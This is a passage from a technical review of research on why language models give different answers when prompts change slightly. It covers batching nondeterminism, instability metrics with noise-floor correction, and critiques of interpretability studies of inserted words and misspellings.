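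Accuracy also stays the same when a system changes from one wrong answer to another. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) examines repeated runs of a system that searches either a smaller or a larger document collection before it answers. On one benchmark, the larger collection changed the system's answer to 40 questions. For 35 of them, none of the answers matched the reference answer, so the changes did not affect accuracy.

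Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding to keep sampling noise out of their comparison. This removes most of the randomness, but some can remain.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a blog post with the same title, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

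Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. In the original post, from September 2025, Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines name this as the main cause of varying replies. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they explain that batch size varies with server load. The computation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, but the same request may land in a different batch next time.

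The resulting differences are tiny and change the model's choice only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's next-token choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. With 16-bit numbers, the choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes came from the 4.3% of steps where the scores of the two leading tokens differed by less than 0.05. With more precise 32-bit numbers, no choices changed.

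At a rate of 0.19% per token, a 300-token solution would differ somewhere about 43% of the time if the changes were independent. In a separate test on GSM8K, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of outputs differed between the two settings before they applied a remedy. Outputs that differ in wording can still reach the same final answer.

They also found that the effect of batching depends on the length of the text. For one model, batching had no effect at 512 tokens but altered more than half of the score gaps at 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16. A researcher who finds that a clean prompt gives repeatable results therefore can't assume that the same prompt with an extra word will do so.

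In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size to measure the effect on benchmark scores. On MATH-500, the standard deviation of accuracy across these set-ups was between 0.8 and 1.6 points. It reached 9.15 points for a reasoning model on AIME 2024, but that is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. If each condition is measured in a single greedy run, a fall of one or two points after an insertion could easily come from the hardware. Yuan and colleagues recommend either several sampled runs with error bars or 32-bit precision for a single greedy run.

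Repeat runs matter for current commercial models too. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked three OpenAI models the same MMLU questions twice, and also asked them again with the answer options in a different order.

| Model | Choice changed when asked again | Choice changed when options reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

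GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering the options changed the choice more often than repeating the run did, by more than chance would explain. Without the repeat runs, all of these changes would have looked like sensitivity to the order of the options.

### Measuring the change on each question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used repeated runs in *The Illusion of Robustness*, their study of meaningless text. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words of three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm", and removed any that resembled common English words. They used the rest to make ten texts of 10,000 tokens each and put one before each question as a separate message. They took 190 questions from GPQA and 500 each from MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

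The models answered each question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten texts, at a temperature of 1. They gave a brief explanation with each answer. Reasoning was off, or at the lowest level for models that have no off setting.

Let s(i,0) be the probability that a model answers question i correctly without added text, and s(i,j) the probability with text j. Zhang and colleagues estimate both from the share of correct answers. The change on question i is

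Δ(i) = [s(i,1) + … + s(i,10)] / 10 − s(i,0).

Instability is the mean size of this change over all N questions, ignoring its direction:

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δ(i)|.

Worst-tail degradation is the mean fall among the tenth of questions that lose the most:

worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) Σ Δ(i), summed over the m = N/10 questions with the lowest Δ(i).

Suppose that one of ten questions falls by 40 points, another rises by 40 and the other eight don't change. The average change is then zero, instability is 8 points and worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

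Because Δ(i) averages over ten texts, these measures capture the effect the texts have in common. If one text helps on a question and another harms it equally, the two effects cancel before instability is calculated. The scores may therefore understate the effect of a single text.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Both measures are above zero even when the added text has no effect, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with or without the text. The difference between two sets of 20 runs then has a standard deviation of

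√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.158,

or 15.8 points. The average size of a normally distributed difference is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. That gives 12.6 points of apparent instability from chance alone. For a question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time, the figure is between 7 and 8 points, and for one that it always gets right, it is zero.

Chance inflates worst-tail degradation further, just as it exaggerates the worst result in a search for harmful sentences.

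Zhang and colleagues estimate the noise floor with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from data already collected. For each question, they draw a mock baseline and ten mock text conditions from the 20 answers given without added text, so any difference between these must be noise. They repeat the draw 1,000 times, compute both measures each time and subtract each measure's average from its observed value. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, observed instability was 9.5 points and the noise floor was 4.6, which leaves 4.9.

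This subtraction removes too much when the effect is real, because noise and a real change partly overlap. If a question truly rises from 50% to 70%, the measured change averages about 21 points in size, and subtracting 12.6 leaves fewer than 9 of the real 20. This probably explains an odd result for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA. Its accuracy fell by 2.1 points on average, so the mean size of its changes on single questions must be at least 2.1, but its adjusted instability is only 1.2.

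There is also a smaller error in the other direction. A model that gets a question wrong one time in thirty has about an even chance of answering it correctly in all 20 baseline runs, in which case the bootstrap assigns that question no noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the effect.

They also measured worst-tail degradation with a cleaner method. They split the runs in half, used one half to pick the worst tenth of questions, and used the other to measure the fall on those questions. These estimates were higher than the adjusted scores in 31 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, so the main results for the worst tenth, if anything, understate the fall.

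### Stable averages and unstable questions

The table shows the results on GPQA, in percentage points. Instability and the fall in the worst tenth are net of the noise floor.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average change | Instability | Fall in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
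| Grok 4.20 | 54.5 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's average moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, while its instability ranged from 1.4 to 4.9 points. Mistral-Large-3 lost 3.0 points on average on GPQA but 53.2 points on its worst tenth of the questions. That tenth contains 19 questions, so the figure is imprecise. The split-half method gives 61.7 points, with a 95% interval from 40.0 to 74.8.

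Some averages did change, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 points on SimpleQA and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 on GPQA. The average change is total gains minus total losses, and instability is their sum, so gains and losses can be calculated from these two figures. Gemini's gains on GPQA come to about 11 points and its losses to 2.5. For GPT-5.5, gains of 2.8 points and losses of 2.2 nearly cancel.

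The changes differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the mean correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Sampling error alone can't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split one model's runs in half and computed the changes separately for each half, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.73. A developer therefore can't use one model to find the questions on which another will be fragile.

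### Short texts, other texts and more reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the pseudo-word text for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. The shortest version had 10 tokens, about 21 characters or three pseudo-words. It is the study's closest case to a single inserted word, although it came before the question and had no meaning. It still caused some instability and worst-tail degradation. Longer texts generally did more harm, but GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped growing after 100 tokens.

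Inserting 10 tokens mostly affected different questions than inserting 10,000 did. The correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for GPT-5.5. Results for very long texts therefore help little in predicting which questions a stray word would disturb.

Changes at 10 and 100 tokens were more alike, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.54, but part of this similarity may be artificial. If both lengths share the same 20 baseline runs, a baseline that is low by chance makes results on that question appear to improve at both lengths. The shared baseline would produce a correlation of 0.5 even if neither text had any effect.

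Text more natural than pseudo-words also caused instability. Zhang and colleagues tried random real tokens, random web pages and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the benchmark. The conversation caused the most instability in GPT-5.4, perhaps because it most resembled the task. No type of text was consistently the most harmful, since pseudo-words caused the largest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro but the smallest on SimpleQA.

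The effect was smaller when the model had more room to write out its reasoning, as in the free-form rerun of the single-word experiment. The table compares GPT-4.1's results when it gave a brief explanation with its results when it had to think step by step.

| Benchmark | Instability, brief | Instability, step by step | Worst tenth, brief | Worst tenth, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
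| GPQA | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

The small scores on Humanity's Last Exam are partly a floor effect, because GPT-4.1's accuracy there was only 3.8% even without inserted words. The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA than on MMLU-Pro or GPQA, plausibly because writing out steps doesn't help much with recalling a fact.

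In GPT-5.4, switching from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures. Going from medium to high effort did not further reduce worst-tail degradation. Calculation errors had largely disappeared at high effort, but the model still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different problem from the one in the prompt.

One of GPT-5.4's replies without reasoning shows how such an error can start. The model was asked for 22 / 2 + 9 and first chose the option for 19, both with and without pseudo-words before the question. In the clean version, it reached 20 in its explanation and corrected its choice. With the pseudo-words, it wrote that 11 + 9 is 19, which matched its first choice.

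### Which questions change

To test whether unclear questions are easier to disturb, Zhang and colleagues had three models flag questions as ambiguous or incomplete. The number of flags had almost no correlation with the size or direction of GPT-5.4's changes.

The model's own uncertainty was a better predictor of the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the accuracy on a question without added text, so it is highest when the model is right half the time. Using the same runs to measure both uncertainty and change inflated the correlation, because the two measurements shared random errors. With separate runs, uncertainty had a correlation of 0.21 with the squared size of the change. Because the estimates are noisy, the highest correlation they could have observed was about 0.43. Uncertainty had almost no correlation with the direction of the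 change.

Part of this relationship might come from the probability scale, which is compressed near 0 and 1 and so leaves more room for change on uncertain questions. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), and raising them by 0.5 moves 50% to 62% but 98% only to 98.8%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis in log-odds, the correlation was still 0.21, so compression doesn't seem to explain all of it.

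The results from reordering the answer options agree. In open models, Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of the two leading options in the original order. When a question whose answer changed was paired at random with one whose answer did not, the changed question had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. Near-ties also explain why it is hard to predict whether a disturbance will help or hurt. When the right option is slightly ahead, a disturbance can change the result only from correct to incorrect, and when it is slightly behind, only from incorrect to correct.

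### Does higher accuracy mean greater stability?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, report a strong relationship between performance and stability. They took 12,000 instructions and had a model write ten variants of each, which makes 132,000 prompts. Another model answered every prompt once, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, they computed the mean and standard deviation (SD) of its 11 scores and fitted the line

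mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × SD, with R² = 0.70.

They call this a scaling law and conclude that prompts with higher average scores are more robust.

Having a maximum score produces some relationship of this kind. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, which gives 50 points at 50% accuracy, 30 at 90% and 10 at 99%. For scores from 1 to 100, the mean only sets an upper limit on the standard deviation. At a mean of 80, that limit is about 40, while the fitted line gives about 13, so the maximum score can't explain the result by itself.

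A softer ceiling could. Suppose that a good answer to any instruction scores 93.6, and that k of the 11 answers score lower by the same amount d. Then

mean = 93.6 − (k/11) × d and SD = d × √(k(11 − k)) / 11,

so that

mean = 93.6 − √(k / (11 − k)) × SD.

With k = 6, the slope is −1.095, close to the reported −1.083. Instructions that differ only in how much the weaker answers lose would therefore fall on nearly the same line, even with no further link between quality and robustness. The real scores are certainly less tidy, but the line alone is still weak evidence of a law.

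The prompts make such losses likely. Of the ten variants, two added unrelated background, two made the request vaguer and two added typing errors. The judge compared every answer with the original instruction, so a reasonable answer to a vaguer request could still lose marks.

The scoring also adds variation unrelated to wording. The judge saw all 11 answers together and was told to use the full range and to give different scores even for subtle differences. Xie and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt, so they can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation in the answers or the judging. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for example, two judge models changed their preference between the same two answers in 13% to 14% of repeated trials on average, though the median task was much more stable.

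Xie and colleagues also tested their explanation by adding technical terms and explicit instructions to prompts. In code writing, the mean score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. In creative writing, the standard deviation fell proportionally more, from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6. Answers to health questions also became more uniform and worse, though their quality dropped less.

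Ok and colleagues tested how much of the link between accuracy and answer changes comes from the ceiling on how many answers can change. With K options, each shown once in every position, the share of questions whose answer changes can't exceed K × (1 − accuracy). A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can change its answer on at most 20% of them. Below 75% accuracy, the limit is above 100% and has no effect. Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models changed their answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95.

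Where the limit applied, it could account for the whole relationship. For four-option questions, the observed correlation was −0.94, and shuffled data that respected the same limit gave −0.95. Where the limit had no effect, the correlation was still −0.88, while shuffled data gave zero. The link near 100% accuracy may therefore result from the limit alone, but at lower accuracy there is a real association. This is to be expected, since a model that is guessing is less likely to repeat its answer.

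Training can raise both accuracy and instability. Zhang and colleagues compared Google's Gemma-4-12B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, using MMLU questions with 1,000 tokens of meaningless text added. They measured the probability of the correct option directly, which avoids sampling noise. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but instability rose from 6.7 to 8.4 points, and the fall in the worst tenth grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

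## What changes inside the model

A changed answer shows that an inserted word affected a model, but finding out how requires examining the computation between the prompt and the answer. Shimgekar and colleagues measured this computation for single inserted words and concluded that the words may redirect it away from stable reasoning. The study of misspelt prompts by Zhu and colleagues provides stronger evidence about causes, because they also altered the computation and checked whether the answers changed.

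### How an attribution graph traces an answer

A language model keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each token of the prompt and updates it layer by layer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attention layers, which move information between tokens, from multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The last token's final hidden state determines the scores, or logits, of the possible next tokens.

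The individual numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates an MLP using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable trigger. One in Gemma-2-2B, for example, responds most strongly to "Banana", "Monkey" and "banan".

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a way to trace an answer through such features. Researchers first substitute transcoders for the MLPs, which produces a replacement model. They run a prompt through it and record how active each feature is. For that prompt, they then hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed, which makes the effects of features on each other linear, as the blog summary *Paper of the Day* explains. The direct effect of a feature s on another feature or a logit t is

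effect = a(s) × w(s,t),

where a(s) is the feature's activation and w(s,t) is the strength of the connection. If a "banana" feature has an activation of 7 and a connection of −0.02 to the logit for "15", it directly lowers that logit by 0.14. It can also act indirectly through other features. An attribution graph is the network of all these effects, and a feature's influence measures how much it contributes to the final prediction.

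The graph is an approximation. The *circuit-tracer* library adds error nodes to represent the part of the computation that the transcoders fail to reproduce. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs partially reveal the steps behind an output.

Shimgekar and colleagues used this library on three small open models. The replacement models' accuracy differed from the originals' by 1.8 points on average and 4.7 at most. The largest difference occurred with random words, in a model that was not part of their main experiment.

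| Model | Original, clean | Original, random word | Replacement, clean | Replacement, random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 25.7% | 15.3% | 27.3% | 16.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 14.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.0% | 28.3% | 29.3% | 23.7% |

The original Qwen3-1.7B lost no accuracy with random words, but its replacement lost 5.7 points, so the graphs for this model may describe a failure that the original did not have. The paper's main internal results pool the three models, so they don't show whether Qwen3-1.7B had the same internal changes as Gemma-2-2B, which lost 10 points. If it did, those changes would not explain the lost accuracy well.

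### Core and variant features

For each question, the researchers built graphs for the different inserted words and rescaled the activations within each graph. They then calculated the variance of every feature's activation across the K graphs:

Var(v) = variance of a₁(v), a₂(v), …, a_K(v).

They called the quarter of features with the lowest variance "core" and the quarter with the highest variance "variant". They interpret core features as supporting stable reasoning and variant features as sensitive to wording. These are the changes on ARC-Easy relative to the clean question.

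| Inserted word | Core activation | Core influence | Variant activation | Variant influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | −40% | −27% | +108% | +17% |
| Random | −32% | −26% | +155% | +55% |
| Mildly toxic | −32% | −21% | +114% | +21% |
| Moderately toxic | −42% | −39% | +145% | +27% |
| Highly toxic | −39% | −24% | +163% | +70% |

All the increases in variant features are statistically significant. The decreases in core features are significant only for moderately and highly toxic words, so the 32% fall with random words could be due to chance.

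Toxicity adds little to the effect of inserting a word. Random words raised variant activation almost as much as highly toxic ones on ARC-Easy and MMLU, and slightly more on GSM8K. In the paper's regression, variant features respond more to toxicity than core features do, but the coefficient for activation is 0.367 on ARC-Easy and only 0.011 on GSM8K and 0.030 on MMLU.

### Do inserted words redirect computation?

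The feature selection method could produce much of this pattern. Suppose the baker problem activates a bread feature at 5 under every wording, and adding "banana" activates a "banana" feature at 7. The bread feature counts as core because its activation never varies, and the "banana" feature counts as variant because it is active only when the word is present. Adding the word then raises average variant activation, even if the rest of the computation stays the same.

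The fall in core activation could also be an artefact of rescaling. In the same example, if rescaling divides each activation by the total, the bread feature's share falls by 58%, from 5/5 on the clean question to 5/12 with "banana", although its activation is still 5. The paper doesn't specify how it rescales activations or whether the reported averages use the rescaled values, so this is only a possibility. Such rescaling would explain why features selected for their stability lose a third or more of their activation.

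The paper's examples of the most active features fit this simpler explanation. They include features for "banana" or "quantum" with random words, and for "please" and its variants with polite words. The same feature is often the most active for questions from different benchmarks. This shows that the model has represented the extra word, which it would have to do even to ignore it.

How strongly the word activates its feature is also a poor indicator of harm. The highest activation in these examples is 16.45, for a polite word in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Highly toxic words reached at most 12.60 in any of the three models.

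The percentages make small effects look large. Average variant activation on ARC-Easy rose from 0.051 to 0.130 with random words. That is a 155% increase because the starting value was so low, but the standardised effect (Cohen's d) was 0.092. If the individual changes were normally distributed, an effect of this size would mean that activation rose in about 54% of cases and fell in 46%. Across all the ARC-Easy comparisons, the standardised effects were only about 0.03 to 0.11 in size.

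The test statistics are also hard to reconcile. When polite words are inserted, the statistics for variant features imply about 1,700 paired observations for activation but 6,400 for influence. The paper does not explain the difference.

The internal changes are also not greatest where accuracy falls most, although they should be if redirected computation caused the fall. Polite words reduced core activation more than random words did on all three benchmarks, yet they harmed accuracy less. On MMLU, where random words lowered accuracy in every model of the main experiment, variant influence fell by 19%, though not significantly. Variant activation rose most on GSM8K, by 371%, but the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not fall there. A floor effect could explain the GSM8K result, but not the MMLU result.

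Shimgekar and colleagues compared their two groups of features with randomly chosen ones. The table shows the average size of the change, regardless of direction, across all inserted words and benchmarks.

| Features | Activation | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 41% | 40% |
| Random | 122% | 45% |
| Variant | 202% | 49% |

The researchers selected features by activation alone, so the order for activation follows from the selection. They argue that the same order for influence suggests distinct roles, since they did not select for influence. However, a feature's influence depends on its activation, as the formula for direct effects shows, so some of the order would carry over. The differences in influence are also small, and on MMLU, variant features changed less than core ones.

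The procedure does not establish that core features do any reasoning. A feature that responds to the question mark would be just as stable as one that tracks the number of boxes. A more convincing analysis would select features using some inserted words and measure them with others. It would also compare questions whose answers changed with those whose answers stayed the same.

The researchers call the redirection of computation one possible interpretation, describe the graphs as approximate, and warn against treating interpretability results as definitive causal explanations. They didn't change any features inside the models and leave that to future work. Yet their discussion section describes the growing influence of variant features as a mechanistic explanation for lower reliability, a claim the measurements alone can't support.

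### Attention to misspelt words

A misspelling changes the question's own tokens, whereas an inserted word such as "banana" leaves them unchanged. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu and colleagues measured token fragmentation as the number of new tokens a change introduces, divided by the number of tokens in the clean prompt. Across four tokenizers, with one word in ten altered, keyboard errors averaged 0.039 and filler phrases 0.015.

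They then measured how much attention the fragments received. When a model processes token i, it gives each available token j a weight

A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s(i,k)), where the sum runs over all available tokens k.

The score s(i,j) measures how well token j matches the query at token i. The attention weights add up to 1 and determine how much information comes from each token. The diversion ratio is the share of total attention that goes to corrupted tokens. With letters swapped in one word in ten, the ratio ranged from 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.31 in Qwen3.5-9B. With filler, it stayed below 0.025 at every rate tested.

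Zhu and colleagues call this effect attention diversion. In one GSM8K problem, keyboard errors increased the prompt from 48 to 63 tokens. Fragments received 67% of the attention in layers 12 to 15, and Llama-3.1-8B's answer changed from 14 to 4. This example is extreme, because the model's average diversion ratio with keyboard errors at that rate was only 0.08.

The amount of diverted attention was a poor predictor of harm. Llama-3.1-8B diverted less attention on GSM8K than on a reading benchmark, yet lost far more accuracy on GSM8K. When Zhu and colleagues accounted for whether an error fell in a number, the diversion ratio no longer significantly predicted which answers would change. Attention also shifted when they damaged an irrelevant sentence, though this did little harm. Attention can therefore shift without causing a wrong answer, just as a "banana" feature can activate without causing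 one.

### Restoring attention and token content

Zhu and colleagues first tried two separate repairs on Llama-3.1-8B. One replaced about three corrupted embeddings per prompt (the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model) with similar ones from the clean prompt. This raised GSM8K accuracy from 42% to 52%, while accuracy on clean prompts was 80%. The other repair reduced attention to tokens with unusual hidden states, which lowered GSM8K accuracy by up to 31 points.

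The researchers infer from this loss that the model uses the fragments to work out the intended words. That is plausible, but the procedure may do harm of its own. It multiplies each attention weight by

1 / (1 + exp(λ × d(j))),

where d(j) is the distance of token j's hidden state from the average and λ sets the strength. This factor can't exceed one half, so the procedure at least halves every weight, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling the weights afterwards. Running the same procedure on clean prompts would show how much of the loss has nothing to do with misspellings.

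The main experiment tested attention and token content together. For 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters, Zhu and colleagues ran four models with clean attention scores, clean embeddings, both or neither. Since the misspelt prompt usually has more tokens, they first matched each of its tokens to a counterpart in the clean prompt. If one clean token matched K fragments, they subtracted log K from its attention score for each fragment. The fragments then received the right total, because

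K × exp(s − log K) = exp(s).

The table gives the approximate change in correct answers relative to the misspelt prompt with no repair.

| Model | Answers lost to misspelling | Clean attention | Clean content | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 |

Restoring clean attention alone made three of the models significantly worse. The paper's explanation is that attention went to the right place but retrieved damaged content. If "boxes" has become "bxoes", attention meant for "boxes" retrieves information from the fragments of "bxoes". Restoring clean content alone significantly improved results only in Llama. Both repairs together recovered 45% to 71% of the lost answers in three models, while Qwen's result was too imprecise to show a gain or a loss.

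The size of the combined effect is

interaction = both − clean attention − clean content.

For Llama, the interaction is 24 + 14 − 19, or 19 answers. The interaction was significantly positive in all four models, which supports the conclusion that attention and content depend on each other. But much of it comes from the harm done by clean attention alone, which accounts for 14 of the 19 answers in Llama. Using both repairs in Llama gained only five more answers than clean content alone.

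Imposing attention scores from a different run could itself be harmful. The researchers checked that their code changed nothing when the two prompts were identical, but that doesn't rule out harm when they differ. Imposing scores from a correctly spelt paraphrase would be a useful control. The experiment also covers only one benchmark and one error rate.

Even with these limits, this experiment is much better evidence about causes than the comparison of core and variant features, because Zhu and colleagues changed specific parts of the computation and measured the effect on the answers. The results could have contradicted their expectations, and for Qwen they partly did.

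### Why restoring the clean tokens is not a test of reasoning

In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced the fragments of every misspelt word with the exact tokens of the original word. Accuracy returned to the clean level in all four models. They conclude that the misspellings damaged only the models' input and left their reasoning intact, because correct tokens would not have restored performance if the reasoning had been damaged too.

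They also call the result a ceiling that holds by construction. Restoring all the original tokens recreates the clean prompt, so a model with greedy decoding will give the same answers as it does to the clean prompt, apart from small numerical differences.

A prompt doesn't alter a model's weights, so a misspelling can't do damage that lasts after it is removed. Deleting "banana" from the end of the baker problem would likewise restore the clean result, whatever the word had done to the computation. This weakens the argument about reasoning, because a program that had merely memorised the answers to the clean questions would also answer correctly once the misspelling was removed.

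The result rules out a lasting loss of ability, but the clean scores had already shown that the models could solve those problems. The written working could help to settle the separate question of whether a model's reasoning stays intact while it processes a misspelt prompt. If a typo turns 6 boxes into 60 and the model correctly calculates 231, its arithmetic was sound and only the input was wrong, whereas if it writes that 60 × 4 is 200, the error is in the calculation.

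### The Taylor-expansion account

Two papers from 2026 offer general theories of why models are sensitive to wording. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a smooth function of its hidden state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let Δh = h₁ − h₀. A Taylor expansion approximates the change in the log-probability of an answer y:

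log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh,

where the gradient g gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of this change:

|g · Δh| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If the two prompts have nearly the same hidden state, or if the answer hardly depends on it, the probability can't change much.

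Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, g is (0.3, 0.4), and the wording shifts the state by (3, 4). The lengths of g and the shift are 0.5 and 5, so the limit is 2.5. The actual change is 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4, which is also 2.5, and the probability changes by a factor of about 12. A shift of (4, −3) has the same length and the same limit, but the actual change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. The change depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size, so a high limit shows only that a large change is possible.

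To change which answer is most likely, the inserted word must also shift the log-probabilities of competing answers by different amounts. If "banana" lowers the log-probabilities of "15" and "24" equally, whichever of the two was more likely stays more likely.

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this growth, so the limit rose. Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that typing errors did more harm.

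Liu and Chu contrast this growth with an image classifier that pulled pictures of the same class together. They conclude that language models disperse similar inputs instead of clustering them. But the two measurements are not directly comparable. They scaled every image vector to length 1, which limits the distance between any two to 2. The language-model distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, so part of its growth could come from longer hidden states rather than larger differences in direction.

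The first-order approximation is also least reliable for large shifts, where it matters most to the theory. It is accurate for small shifts, but for large ones the neglected terms can make the real change exceed the calculated limit. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors in functions as complex as language models.

They also overwrote one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt, then let the remaining layers run. In Qwen1.5-4B, this reduced the average gap in log-probability from 2.49 to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the model, and to 0.73 when done three quarters of the way through. At 0.73, the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2, down from about 12 without the change.

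This supports the idea that differences in hidden states carry the effect of wording, but some of the reduction is again almost guaranteed by the method. The later the researchers copy the state, the fewer layers remain in which the two computations can diverge, and copying it at the very end would make the predictions identical. The experiment also doesn't identify which part of the difference in hidden states matters.

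Some of the gap may come from the answer format. Several templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. A model can reasonably give the letter "B" a high probability after "Answer:" and a lower one where a new line would normally come first. This could also help explain why, in all but two models, templates accounted for more of the variation in logits than questions did.

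### The interaction account

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split a model's score for an answer into contributions from combinations of words. The score, v, is the log-odds of the correct next token. They mask different words and record the score each time. If S is a set of words, its interaction is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × v(R), where the sum runs over all subsets R of S.

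Here v(R) is the score when only the words in R are visible, and |S| is the number of words in S. In the paper's example, "green hand" means a beginner, which neither word conveys alone. Suppose the score for that meaning is −2 with both words masked, −1.5 with only "green" visible, −1.7 with only "hand" visible and 1 with both. The separate contributions are 0.5 for "green" and 0.3 for "hand". The interaction between them is

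1 − (−1.5) − (−1.7) + (−2) = 2.2.

The parts add up to the full score: −2 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 2.2 = 1. The sum always matches, for any model and any set of words, because the formula defines each interaction as whatever the smaller sets leave unexplained. The match is therefore not evidence that the model computes its answer this way. The largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the scores closely, which is a more informative finding.

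The researchers applied this method to 50 open models and mostly changed minor formatting in the prompt template. On a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

To compare models, Qin and colleagues calculated the relative change in each important interaction,

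change = |I₁ − I₂| / ((|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2),

and averaged the results. They used rescaled interactions and counted one as important if its size exceeded 0.1 under either template. The model averages ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. The measure can't exceed 2, and an interaction that reverses its sign always scores exactly 2, even if it only moves from 0.11 to −0.01. High scores can therefore come partly from small interactions that happen to cross zero.

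Instruction-tuned models, larger models and prompts with worked examples had lower scores. Models that use all their parameters for every token also had lower scores than models that send each token to selected parts of the network. These differences came mainly from interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable and improved little.

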